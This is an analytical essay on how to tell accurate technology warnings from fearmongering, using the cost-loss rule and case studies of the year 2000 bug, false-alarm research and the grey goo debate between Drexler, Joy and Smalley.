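# Fearmongering and accurate public communication about the speed and risks of new technology

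## What makes a warning accurate or alarmist

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) traces worries about new technologies from ancient Greek philosophers, who feared what writing would do to society, through eighteenth-century fears of addiction to novels, to a paediatrician in the 1940s who thought children were addicted to radio crime dramas. Many of these fears now look quaint. The public has also been slow to fear things that do kill people, such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988, *The Social Amplification of Risk*).

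A person who speaks publicly about a danger can raise a false alarm, warning of harm that does not come, or miss a danger, saying too little and leaving people unprepared for a real harm. Unless forecasts improve, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions balance these errors differently. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go.

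### Alarm, fearmongering, hype, framing and fear appeals

Suppose a town must decide whether a company may build a large battery storage plant beside a housing estate. An engineer tells the council that a fire there could spread to the houses. Her statement is alarm, which here means any public warning of serious danger, justified or not. Now suppose she calculates the chance of such a fire at one in a thousand over the life of the plant, but tells the council to expect one. She is now fearmongering, because she raises fear beyond what her evidence supports. Fearmongering does not require lying. A councillor who carelessly repeats her prediction without checking it is fearmongering too.

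Hype is exaggeration of what a technology can do, or how soon. The company engages in it if it promises, without any figures to support the claim, to halve every electricity bill within a year. Hype can also be gloomy, as when an opponent claims with as little evidence that the plant will put every electrician in the county out of work. Orben notes that early commentary on the internet split into utopian and dystopian camps that both assumed a technology has fixed powers and affects everybody in the same way. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* accuses AI companies of hype, saying they constantly place artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) months or weeks away as part of a sales pitch to investors. To prove this, a critic has to show that the companies lacked good evidence when they made their forecasts, because a bold forecast based on good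 evidence is not hype.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a matter to stress. One local paper covers the battery store as a fire safety story and another as a jobs story. Every sentence in both may be true, but readers will come away with different ideas of what the council is deciding. This is why researchers who study news coverage look at framing as well as factual errors.

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat, such as a leaflet that shows a burnt-out house and asks people to vote against a plan. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) takes the structure of such arguments from the logician Douglas Walton. The speaker describes a situation that frightens the listener, says that doing A will make it happen to them, and concludes that they should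 not do A. Thierer treats the fear appeals common in internet policy as fallacies. But the form itself is harmless, since "don't touch that cable, it's live" has it too, although a premise can be wrong. Whether frightening people moves them to act is a separate question for experiments to test.

By these definitions, the fault in fearmongering is a mismatch between what the speaker says and the evidence the speaker has at the time, whether or not the harm later occurs. A justified warning can turn out to be a false alarm, and a danger that someone made up can turn out to be real by chance. A warning can also look mistaken because people heeded it and prevented the harm. This is called the preparedness paradox. Some writers loosely call it the prevention paradox, but epidemiologists use that term for something else.

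The nearest scholarly term is "threat inflation", from the study of foreign policy. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, whom Thierer quotes, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Their standard is stricter in one respect, because an honest speaker with poor information could fail it. It is also harder to apply, because the sides in a heated dispute disagree about who is disinterested.

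Sincerity does not make a warning accurate, since a sincere believer can still claim far more than he knows. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who honestly fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. Choosing a message because it tests well is a reason for suspicion, but the message can still be true.

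### Five questions to ask of a warning

The charge of fearmongering needs testing against particular words. Five questions do most of the work.

1. What harm does the speaker claim? "AI is dangerous" covers everything from a wrong answer in a pupil's homework to the end of humanity, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.
2. How probable does the speaker say it is? "Could" is compatible with almost any number. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, whom Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes, thought that forecasters who leave out their uncertainty generally cause the "largest possible reduction in quality and value".
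3. By when? Nobody can ever show a warning without a date to be wrong, and nobody can plan around it.
4. What does the speaker ask the audience to do? Testing a smoke detector needs very little justification. Closing an industry needs a good deal.
5. Did the speaker correct the claim later? Forecasters will make mistakes. One who learns of a mistake and lets the frightening version stand is doing something else.

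The second question involves calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. A forecaster who gives each of two hundred events a 10% chance is well calibrated if about twenty of them happen. If only two happen, she has been overstating the danger, and if sixty happen, she has been understating it. A single outcome is very weak evidence of calibration, since an event given a 5% chance is expected not to happen.

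Calibration is only part of accuracy, though. A forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. And for an event that has never happened, there are no past outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The best substitutes are to check the forecaster's record on other questions and examine the reasoning.

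### The cost-loss rule

How probable must a harm be before a warning is worth acting on? Weather researchers have had a simple answer since the 1950s. Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss if the event strikes people who have not protected themselves. Assume for now that protection works completely. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting pays when C is less than pL, that is, when

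p > C/L.

Take C = 2 and L = 100. The threshold is then 2%. There are four possible outcomes, which Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets out in general form:

| | The event happens | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, people protect themselves | 2 (hit) | 2 (false alarm) |
| No warning, no protection | 100 (miss) | 0 (correct rejection) |

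If the probability is 5%, acting is right because it costs 2, while not acting costs 5 on average. Over twenty such occasions, people who protect themselves every time spend 40, while people who never do can expect to lose about 100, all in one event. But no loss follows nineteen of the twenty warnings, so someone who judged the forecaster by counting false alarms would call the forecaster a failure.

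Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They price the villagers' response at $60 (six people for one hour at $10 each) and the loss at $600 (three sheep at $200 each), so C/L is 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three had been false. This reasoning justifies the boy's cries only if he thought there might be a wolf. In the usual telling he was lying, which the rule doesn't justify at any value of C/L.

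Roulston and Smith then allow for people who stop responding to warnings after false alarms. In their simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so if warnings start at 30%, 30% of people respond. When protection costs little, the best threshold in this model rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service was using for its early warnings. This is a serious argument for holding back warnings, but Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and compliance rather than measuring it, and they call it poorly understood. For rare events and publics with very little tolerance for false alarms, a higher threshold also saved less than 5% of the expected cost in their calculations.

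A rule based on averages may also be wrong for people who fear ruin more than expense, since they have reason to accept more false alarms. Stephenson works through a month of daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes about one day in thirty, with C/L at 0.1. The forecaster should warn on about 8% of the days when nothing happens to keep average losses lowest, but on about 23% to limit losses in an unusually bad month. But Stephenson also notes that forecasting skill tends to fade as events get more extreme, and that for vanishingly rare events a warning system lowers average losses only if it warns much less often than the events occur.

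Price extends the rule to the largest disasters, arguing that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it must be before we may ignore it. The rule runs into several problems at that scale.

The probability may be unknown. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Price replies that rough, contested estimates are all we have, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are right, but they don't fully solve the problem. If honest estimates run from 0.1% to 10% and the threshold is 2%, the rule doesn't give an answer, and a speaker who quotes only the top of the range hides what the audience most needs to know, which is that the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

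If the loss L has no upper limit, C/L can shrink towards zero, and any probability at all seems to justify any sacrifice. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising something so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money. Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities they give for AI are very far from tiny. The second point will not persuade a critic who thinks those probabilities are guesses. Even if a low probability is enough reason to take a danger seriously, that does not by itself justify any particular remedy.

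Protection may cause harm or work poorly. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although, as Kasperson and colleagues point out, these are by far the riskiest phases of running one. Thierer argues that rules that hold back a technology until its makers prove it safe also keep people from learning by using it. Such harms belong in C. If they raise the cost of protection in the example from 2 to 6, the threshold rises to 6%, and a 5% danger no longer justifies acting. If the cost stays at 2 but protection prevents only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises from 2% to 8%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the warning if they assess the cost or effectiveness of protection differently.

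### How risk news grows and shrinks

A warning passes through many people between a specialist's estimate and the public's fear. Kasperson and colleagues called this process the social amplification of risk. They borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which a signal passes through a chain of transmitters that each strengthen some parts, drop others and send on a new message. The transmitters of risk, which they called "stations", include the scientists who assess it, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends.

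Four features of the information matter most in their account. Heavy coverage can raise fear even when it is balanced, because repeated stories keep one danger in view and crowd out others. Open dispute among experts leads people to doubt that anybody understands the hazard. Dramatic claims are memorable, such as the report during the Three Mile Island accident that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbols also bring their own associations, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear power.

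People's response to a warning has effects of its own. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%.

People who react strongly to a small accident are sometimes making a sensible judgment about how likely a worse one is. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains. A minor accident in an unfamiliar system can cause a great stir, because people read it as a sign that the operators are not in control and that worse may follow.

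A warning can also leave out a significant risk, and the omission can begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure over food and water, concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. From the start, politicians, the press and the public heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air.

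Kasperson and colleagues offered this as a "fledgling" framework and did not test it. Some experimental support came later from a 2015 study, described by Jagiello and Hills (2018), in which Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that the sense of risk grew along the way. An alarming headline therefore doesn't prove that the person it quotes was alarmist, and anyone judging the warning needs to find the original words and compare them with the headline.

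The framework's denial that there is any "true" risk for society to distort complicates the idea of exaggeration but does not quite rule it out. Calling a speaker a fearmonger requires only the speaker's words and evidence, which are on record more often than the true size of a risk is.

### "Technopanic" as a criticism

Critics of alarm often use the word "technopanic". In a paper written at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, Thierer uses it to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially its use by the young. The idea comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which described how the press, politicians and accredited experts together portray a group or episode as a threat to society's values.

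Thierer makes a substantial case against such panics. He argues that they breed suspicion between citizens, use up the credibility of those who raise them, distract from worse dangers, and lead to controls on speech and invention. One of his examples is Gmail. Before it launched in 2004, privacy advocates wanted to ban its practice of matching advertisements to the words in messages, and by mid-2012 it had some 425 million users. The number of users shows that people came to accept the practice, but it doesn't settle whether the advocates were wrong about privacy.

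Writers soon applied the word to AI. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, called 2023 and the first months of 2024 banner years for technopanics. *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had already advised lawmakers to pause any new law aimed at generative AI until the panic had reached its final stage. Waiting is sensible if the fears are baseless, but if they are not, it can mean missing a danger. The advice therefore rests on an assumption about the size of p, which is the point in dispute.

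Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, observes that calling a reaction "merely a moral panic" has become a familiar way to deflate the other side in public arguments. The concept requires a reaction out of proportion to the problem, and Garland points out that people can dispute the extent of the problem. Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez (2025), in *Moral panics in social media times*, think that proportion can still be judged, but they call this the hardest part of the theory to handle and report that many people hear the term as an attempt to belittle real troubles. Cohen himself later spoke, provocatively, of good moral panics, which break through denial of cruelty and suffering.

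The list of precedents is also selective. It includes radio, comic books and video games because alarm about them came to look foolish, and it omits smoking and radon, where warnings were justified. Thierer accepts that a ban may be right for some technologies, and gives private possession of uranium as an example, because the potential for catastrophe is too great. This reasoning is consistent with the cost-loss rule when L, the potential loss, is very large.

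## The year 2000 computer bug: a warning followed by little damage

The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was a fault in how many computers stored dates. Programmers in the 1960s wrote 1957 as 57 because punched cards had only 80 columns and storage was expensive. A program could work out a child's age by subtracting the two-digit birth year from the current one. For a child born in 1995, this gave the right answer in 1999 (99 − 95 = 4) but a wrong one in 2000 (00 − 95 = −95). *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a version of this error at Berlin's German Opera, where the payroll software treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a state subsidy. The same fault could make a shop's terminal reject a valid credit card as expired.

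Programmers could correct software, although this cost money. The chips built into lifts, pumps and production lines, known as "embedded systems", were harder to inspect. Many of the worst predictions were about these chips.

### From a technical warning to the end of the world

The computer scientist Robert Bemer and 47 colleagues began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960, according to a timeline in Time. Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, but EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* reports that they changed nothing because the year 2000 seemed too far away. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, published "Doomsday 2000" in a magazine for technology managers, arguing that the bug could cause massive disruption and a recession. The title was lurid, but there was evidence of a real fault. That same year, when staff at NORAD, the North American air defence command, set their computer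 clocks to 1 January 2000, the missile warning system crashed.

By 1998 forecasts varied widely. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special US Senate committee on the problem, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession (reprinted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). In February 1999 his committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, called Y2K a "worldwide collective crisis".

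John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, used the most dramatic language of any senior official. He said that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had already done by early 1998. People were doing much more, and anyone who repeated his warning without the condition misrepresented it as a prediction of what would happen regardless.

The economist John Quiggin was one of the few public sceptics at the time. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how a plausible claim about old mainframe computers spread to personal computers and then to electronic devices of every kind. A 1998 House of Commons Library paper listed vending machines, safes and vehicles among the things that might fail. The most extreme warnings came from writers such as Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist whose work on the bug Quiggin calls apocalyptic. Some of these writers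 hoped the bug would destroy modern society and make way for a simpler one. *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics* (Woudhuysen, 1999) noted that American publishers were selling guides to surviving the chaos and that survivalists were using the bug as a reason to stockpile water and guns.

Few policymakers took North seriously. But Quiggin argues that North was useful to officials who wanted every system checked, because they looked moderate by comparison and could dismiss sceptics as extremists on the other side.

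Americans grew less worried about the bug as 2000 approached. In December 1998, 34% told the polling company Gallup (1999) that they expected major problems, and a year later only 7% did. Between December 1998 and August 1999, the share who had heard "a great deal" about the bug rose from 39% to 64%. Fear fell while awareness grew, even though heavy coverage can raise fear, as Kasperson and colleagues argued. This was perhaps because much of the later news was about repairs. Americans' remaining worry was about other countries, where 70% of those Gallup polled on 28 December 1999 thought major problems were likely.

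### What it cost and what failed

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the bug, and other US estimates ran as high as $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, which Thomas calls poorly evidenced. Many organisations budgeted about a dollar for each line of code. Margaret Beckett, who chaired the British cabinet committee on Y2K, called her government's response "the largest co-ordinated project since the Second World War", according to the description of Kevin Quigley's book on the US and UK efforts, *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure*.

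New Year 2000 passed quietly. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists hundreds of failures, most of which people fixed quickly. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if the film had been rented for a hundred years.

One failure in England did serious harm. In January 2000, a laboratory computer system used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate women's dates of birth. More than 150 pregnant women therefore received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas reports that women at high risk were told they needed no further testing, and that nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

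Some of the damage came from the repairs. A botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility company that had hastily replaced its systems could no longer send accurate bills. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

Official reviews were mostly favourable. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. The UK government said the bug had shown managers how much they depended on information technology, though it told departments to get better at assessing risk. Quiggin complains that neither the American report nor the 17-page Australian one weighed costs against benefits, although Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion.

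Quigley (2008), in *Planning for the Worst, Bringing Out the Best?*, used official sources, interviews and media analysis to examine two US agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Federal Aviation Administration. He concluded that planning for the worst case can show how complex systems depend on one another, but can also lead planners to reject reasonable attempts to limit the work and to ignore other uses for the money.

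### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much danger. This ambiguity is behind the preparedness (or prevention) paradox, which can make a successful warning look like a mistaken one. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated it with a fable in *The last word on Y2K* (2000), in which a medieval town hires rat preventers at great expense, sees no rats, and calls the preventers in to explain the bill.

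Because of this paradox, anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it, even if the warning was wrong. To tell good warnings from bad ones, we need to know what happened to systems that nobody had repaired.

Doing nothing about the bug would clearly have been a mistake. Engineers had tested many computer systems by turning their clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, the reactor's computers shut it down. At a Chrysler car factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

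But the tests also showed that faults in embedded systems were rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Only about 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had a problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. It would have expected at least 800 failures at the earlier rate, but fewer than one at the later rate.

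Quiggin's best evidence comes from countries and businesses that prepared late or very little. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. That November, a semi-official British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Little went wrong in those countries, or at the many American small businesses that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired only their critical systems and otherwise followed a policy of "fix on failure", correcting faults only after they appeared.

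Defenders of the repairs reply that the latecomers benefited from work others had done. This is partly right. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents, because programmers had built tools that found and fixed the errors automatically. Suppliers had also corrected products they sold everywhere, and multinational companies had pressed for repairs in the countries where they operated. Some latecomers set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

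Italy also prepared for the bug. According to figures that Thomas reproduces, it spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The true gap was probably wider, since the Americans had started earlier. The impression that nothing happened is also partly due to underreporting. Thirty-two countries told the official international centre that they had had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in many of them. In France, more than 15% of small businesses had malfunctions, according to the Senate committee.

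Quiggin gives two answers. The first is that borrowed software tools could not have removed the danger if it lay in vast numbers of individual devices. This answer is strong, and the low failure rate of chips supports it. The second is that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. This is weaker, because somebody had to build the tools before anyone could borrow them. The French malfunctions do fit his view fairly well, since the businesses affected evidently fixed their problems without much trouble.

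The repairs to large, date-dependent systems in banks, airlines and government therefore look worthwhile, but the forecasts of cascading collapse and the checking of every device look excessive. Nobody has measured how much of the money went to those repairs and how much went to excessive checking.

Whether the warnings were fearmongering depends on when people gave them. An official who relied on a projected chip failure rate of 2–3% in 1998 was reporting the evidence available at the time. By late 1999, the evidence no longer supported that projection. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of that year, since many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. That slightly overstates the case, because accounting systems process future dates in advance, but a machine's clock would not reach 2000 until midnight on 31 December.

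Some people did exaggerate. Thomas, who led the Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had reason to defend the work, says that suppliers and consultants overstated the threat to sell equipment and services. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. He also describes some exaggeration as "a necessary step" to get people to act. Such exaggeration is fearmongering under this report's definition, even if it was useful.

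People had a motive to avoid blame as well as to make a profit. A manager who argued for less work would have gained little by being right and could have been sued if anything broke, while one who checked everything could always credit the checks if nothing went wrong.

Hardly anyone changed their mind afterwards. More than a year later, Salon's *Bunker fever* (2001) found activists who believed the bug was still doing hidden damage. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory.

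### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other dangers, such as climate change. Roulston and Smith had to assume that false alarms make people less likely to comply with later warnings. Other researchers have tried to measure this effect, mostly with weather warnings, and their results conflict.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from United States tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different rates of past false alarms, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the share of warnings that had been false was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

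Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action, and people's beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the real figure. Those who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to say they took shelter. The surveys relied on self-reports, which is a reason to give the casualty figures more weight. But if residents don't know how often their local warnings are false, the ratio is unlikely to have changed their behaviour.

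Hurricane research is also somewhat reassuring. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened the area within two months in 1996. A false alarm in the first storm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the second.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms make people less likely to follow later warnings. Participants repeatedly saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing, they incurred a large penalty. A computer aid advised them when to salt, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. More false alarms led people to follow the advice less and make worse decisions, but the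 effect was modest, and slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

This may be because someone who hears that there is a 30% chance of ice has no reason to feel misled if none forms, whereas an instruction to salt the roads, given without a probability, seems wrong whenever there is no ice. The participants could also learn over successive nights how far to trust the forecast. Nobody could do that with the year 2000 bug, because the danger had only one date.

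## Grey goo: an image of runaway nanomachines

Grey goo is an imagined accident in nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of millionths of a millimetre. In this accident, tiny machines escape and make copies of themselves out of whatever they touch until they have consumed all life on Earth. Engineers could test for the year 2000 bug by turning a clock forward, but they could not test for grey goo because the machines that were supposed to cause it did not exist. The idea came from a largely hopeful book. Within twenty years it had appeared in a magazine essay, a thriller and a news story about a prince, and the book's author was trying to take it back.

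### The doubling calculation

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed an "assembler", a machine with an arm about a hundred atoms long that would build objects by fixing molecules in place. With a computer and a tape of instructions, an assembler could build a copy of itself. Drexler assumed that such a replicator would contain a billion atoms and place a million of them a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

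If every machine, including each new copy, copies itself every 1,000 seconds, the number of machines doubles each time, and after n doublings there are 2ⁿ machines. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 new ones after ten hours. The masses below assume each machine is mostly carbon and weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg.

| Doublings | Time | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 69 billion | about 1.4 milligrams |
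| 66 | 18 hours | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 1.5 tonnes |
| 138 | 38 hours | 3 × 10⁴¹ | more than the Earth |

In Drexler's calculation, the first machine sat in a bottle of chemicals that would run out long before the machines reached any great mass. The following year, an editorial in the computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) repeated his figures of 68 billion machines and a mass greater than the solar system's, but it had the replicators feeding on "air or mud", which removed the limit set by the bottle.

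The limit matters because copying needs material, energy and room. To complete the last doubling in the table, the machines would have to convert about half the Earth in 17 minutes. Long before that, machines in the middle of the mass would run out of material, and only those at the surface could keep copying. Drexler himself calculated that arms fast enough to build a slab one metre thick in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks, and that this heat might ruin the machinery.

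Elsewhere in the book, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days" if people did not prepare. Robert Freitas first quantified this danger in 2000, in a paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Freitas calculated that machines consuming the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. Destruction over 20 months would still be a catastrophe, but people would have time to respond.

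Bacteria double about as fast as Drexler's machines, but they have not covered the Earth, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler responded that engineers could build replicators more capable than any living cell. But a machine that can find food, extract energy from it and repair itself outdoors is much harder to design than one that runs on prepared chemicals in a tank.

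### Joy's argument for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in a long essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics. He argued that these technologies would require little more than knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information. A small group or even one person could therefore misuse them, and their products could multiply, whereas a bomb blows up only once.

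Joy then considered possible defences. Drexler had suggested protective nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that they might attack the biosphere itself. Another option was colonising space, but that would leave most people behind. That left "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which was extended by the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify than it had been for those weapons, because companies were developing the new technologies for sale and nobody could cleanly separate the dangerous work from the rest.

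Joy was clear about the harm and what he wanted done, but much less clear about the probability. He called the destruction of the biosphere "a grave risk", but the figures he quoted, such as the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, covered all dangers combined. He did say that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years.

The evidence for that date was thin. Physicists had earlier persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work any time soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. But a molecule that works as a switch is a long way from a machine that builds other machines, and nobody had built such an assembler by 2020. Joy openly explained how he reached his forecast, but it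 went well beyond what he knew, which is the defining fault of fearmongering.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, who directed the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Bill Joy within weeks. Drexler had worked with them at Xerox, and they accepted that computer simulations showed his devices were possible in theory. But nobody had explained in detail how to get from a simulation to a working system. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

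Brown and Duguid also thought Joy had overlooked how people respond to technology. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists had predicted apocalypse. Instead, protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. Consumers were also slowing the spread of genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid called warnings like Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because they prompt the action that proves them wrong, and gave the year 2000 bug as an example of a danger that society had averted.

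This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can control a technology, but it works less well against Joy's fear. The neighbours of Chernobyl were worried because an accident had already happened, and people have to survive an accident to learn from it. Joy's point about replicators was that certain kinds of accident must never happen even once. The distance between simulation and machine is a stronger objection to his case, because it gives society time to act before any accident. Brown and Duguid judged that distance well for nanotechnology, saying that useful systems were probably decades away, but less well for computers, which they thought were about as far as ever from the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

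Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with neither side. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) held that the technologies were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If they were inevitable, relinquishment by careful countries would only leave the work to careless ones. But the nuclear history Brown and Duguid described is evidence that societies can slow a technology a good deal without banning it.

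### A thriller and a prince

In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and, according to the University of Toronto Magazine's plot summary, "infect" people and cause them to melt. Crichton was writing fiction rather than a forecast, but the novel gave a mass audience a picture of runaway nanomachines, which Drexler had described mainly with arithmetic.

In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. A member of the expert group then studying nanotechnology for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recalled in Physics World the "banner headlines" about self-replicating robots transforming the planet. Accounts of what the Prince had done vary. Green Lib Dems' *Will grey goo take over the world?* traces the story to his asking questions about a subject few people knew about. Prost (2004), in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*,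 a summary for the French embassy in London, says he read the novel *Prey* and then raised the possibility that goo would wipe out life on Earth. The Prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo".

In the same article he also gave a more ordinary warning, against selling products before anyone had tested them properly. He compared nanotechnology with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects, and said that without proper supervision nanotechnology could "offer similar upsets". The warning caused another fuss in the press, but it was much closer than grey goo to what the experts were about to recommend.

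### Drexler and Smalley

By then scientists who wanted public money for nanotechnology had begun to see the goo story as a threat. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of the American research programme. He had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work, because the fingers needed to control every atom in a reaction would be too fat to fit in the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler challenged him in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between them in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

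Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold whole reactive molecules in position and let them react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant an equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

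In his second letter, Drexler described a factory with no enzymes and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", only computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices. He argued that holding molecules in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that this method could reliably make very few products.

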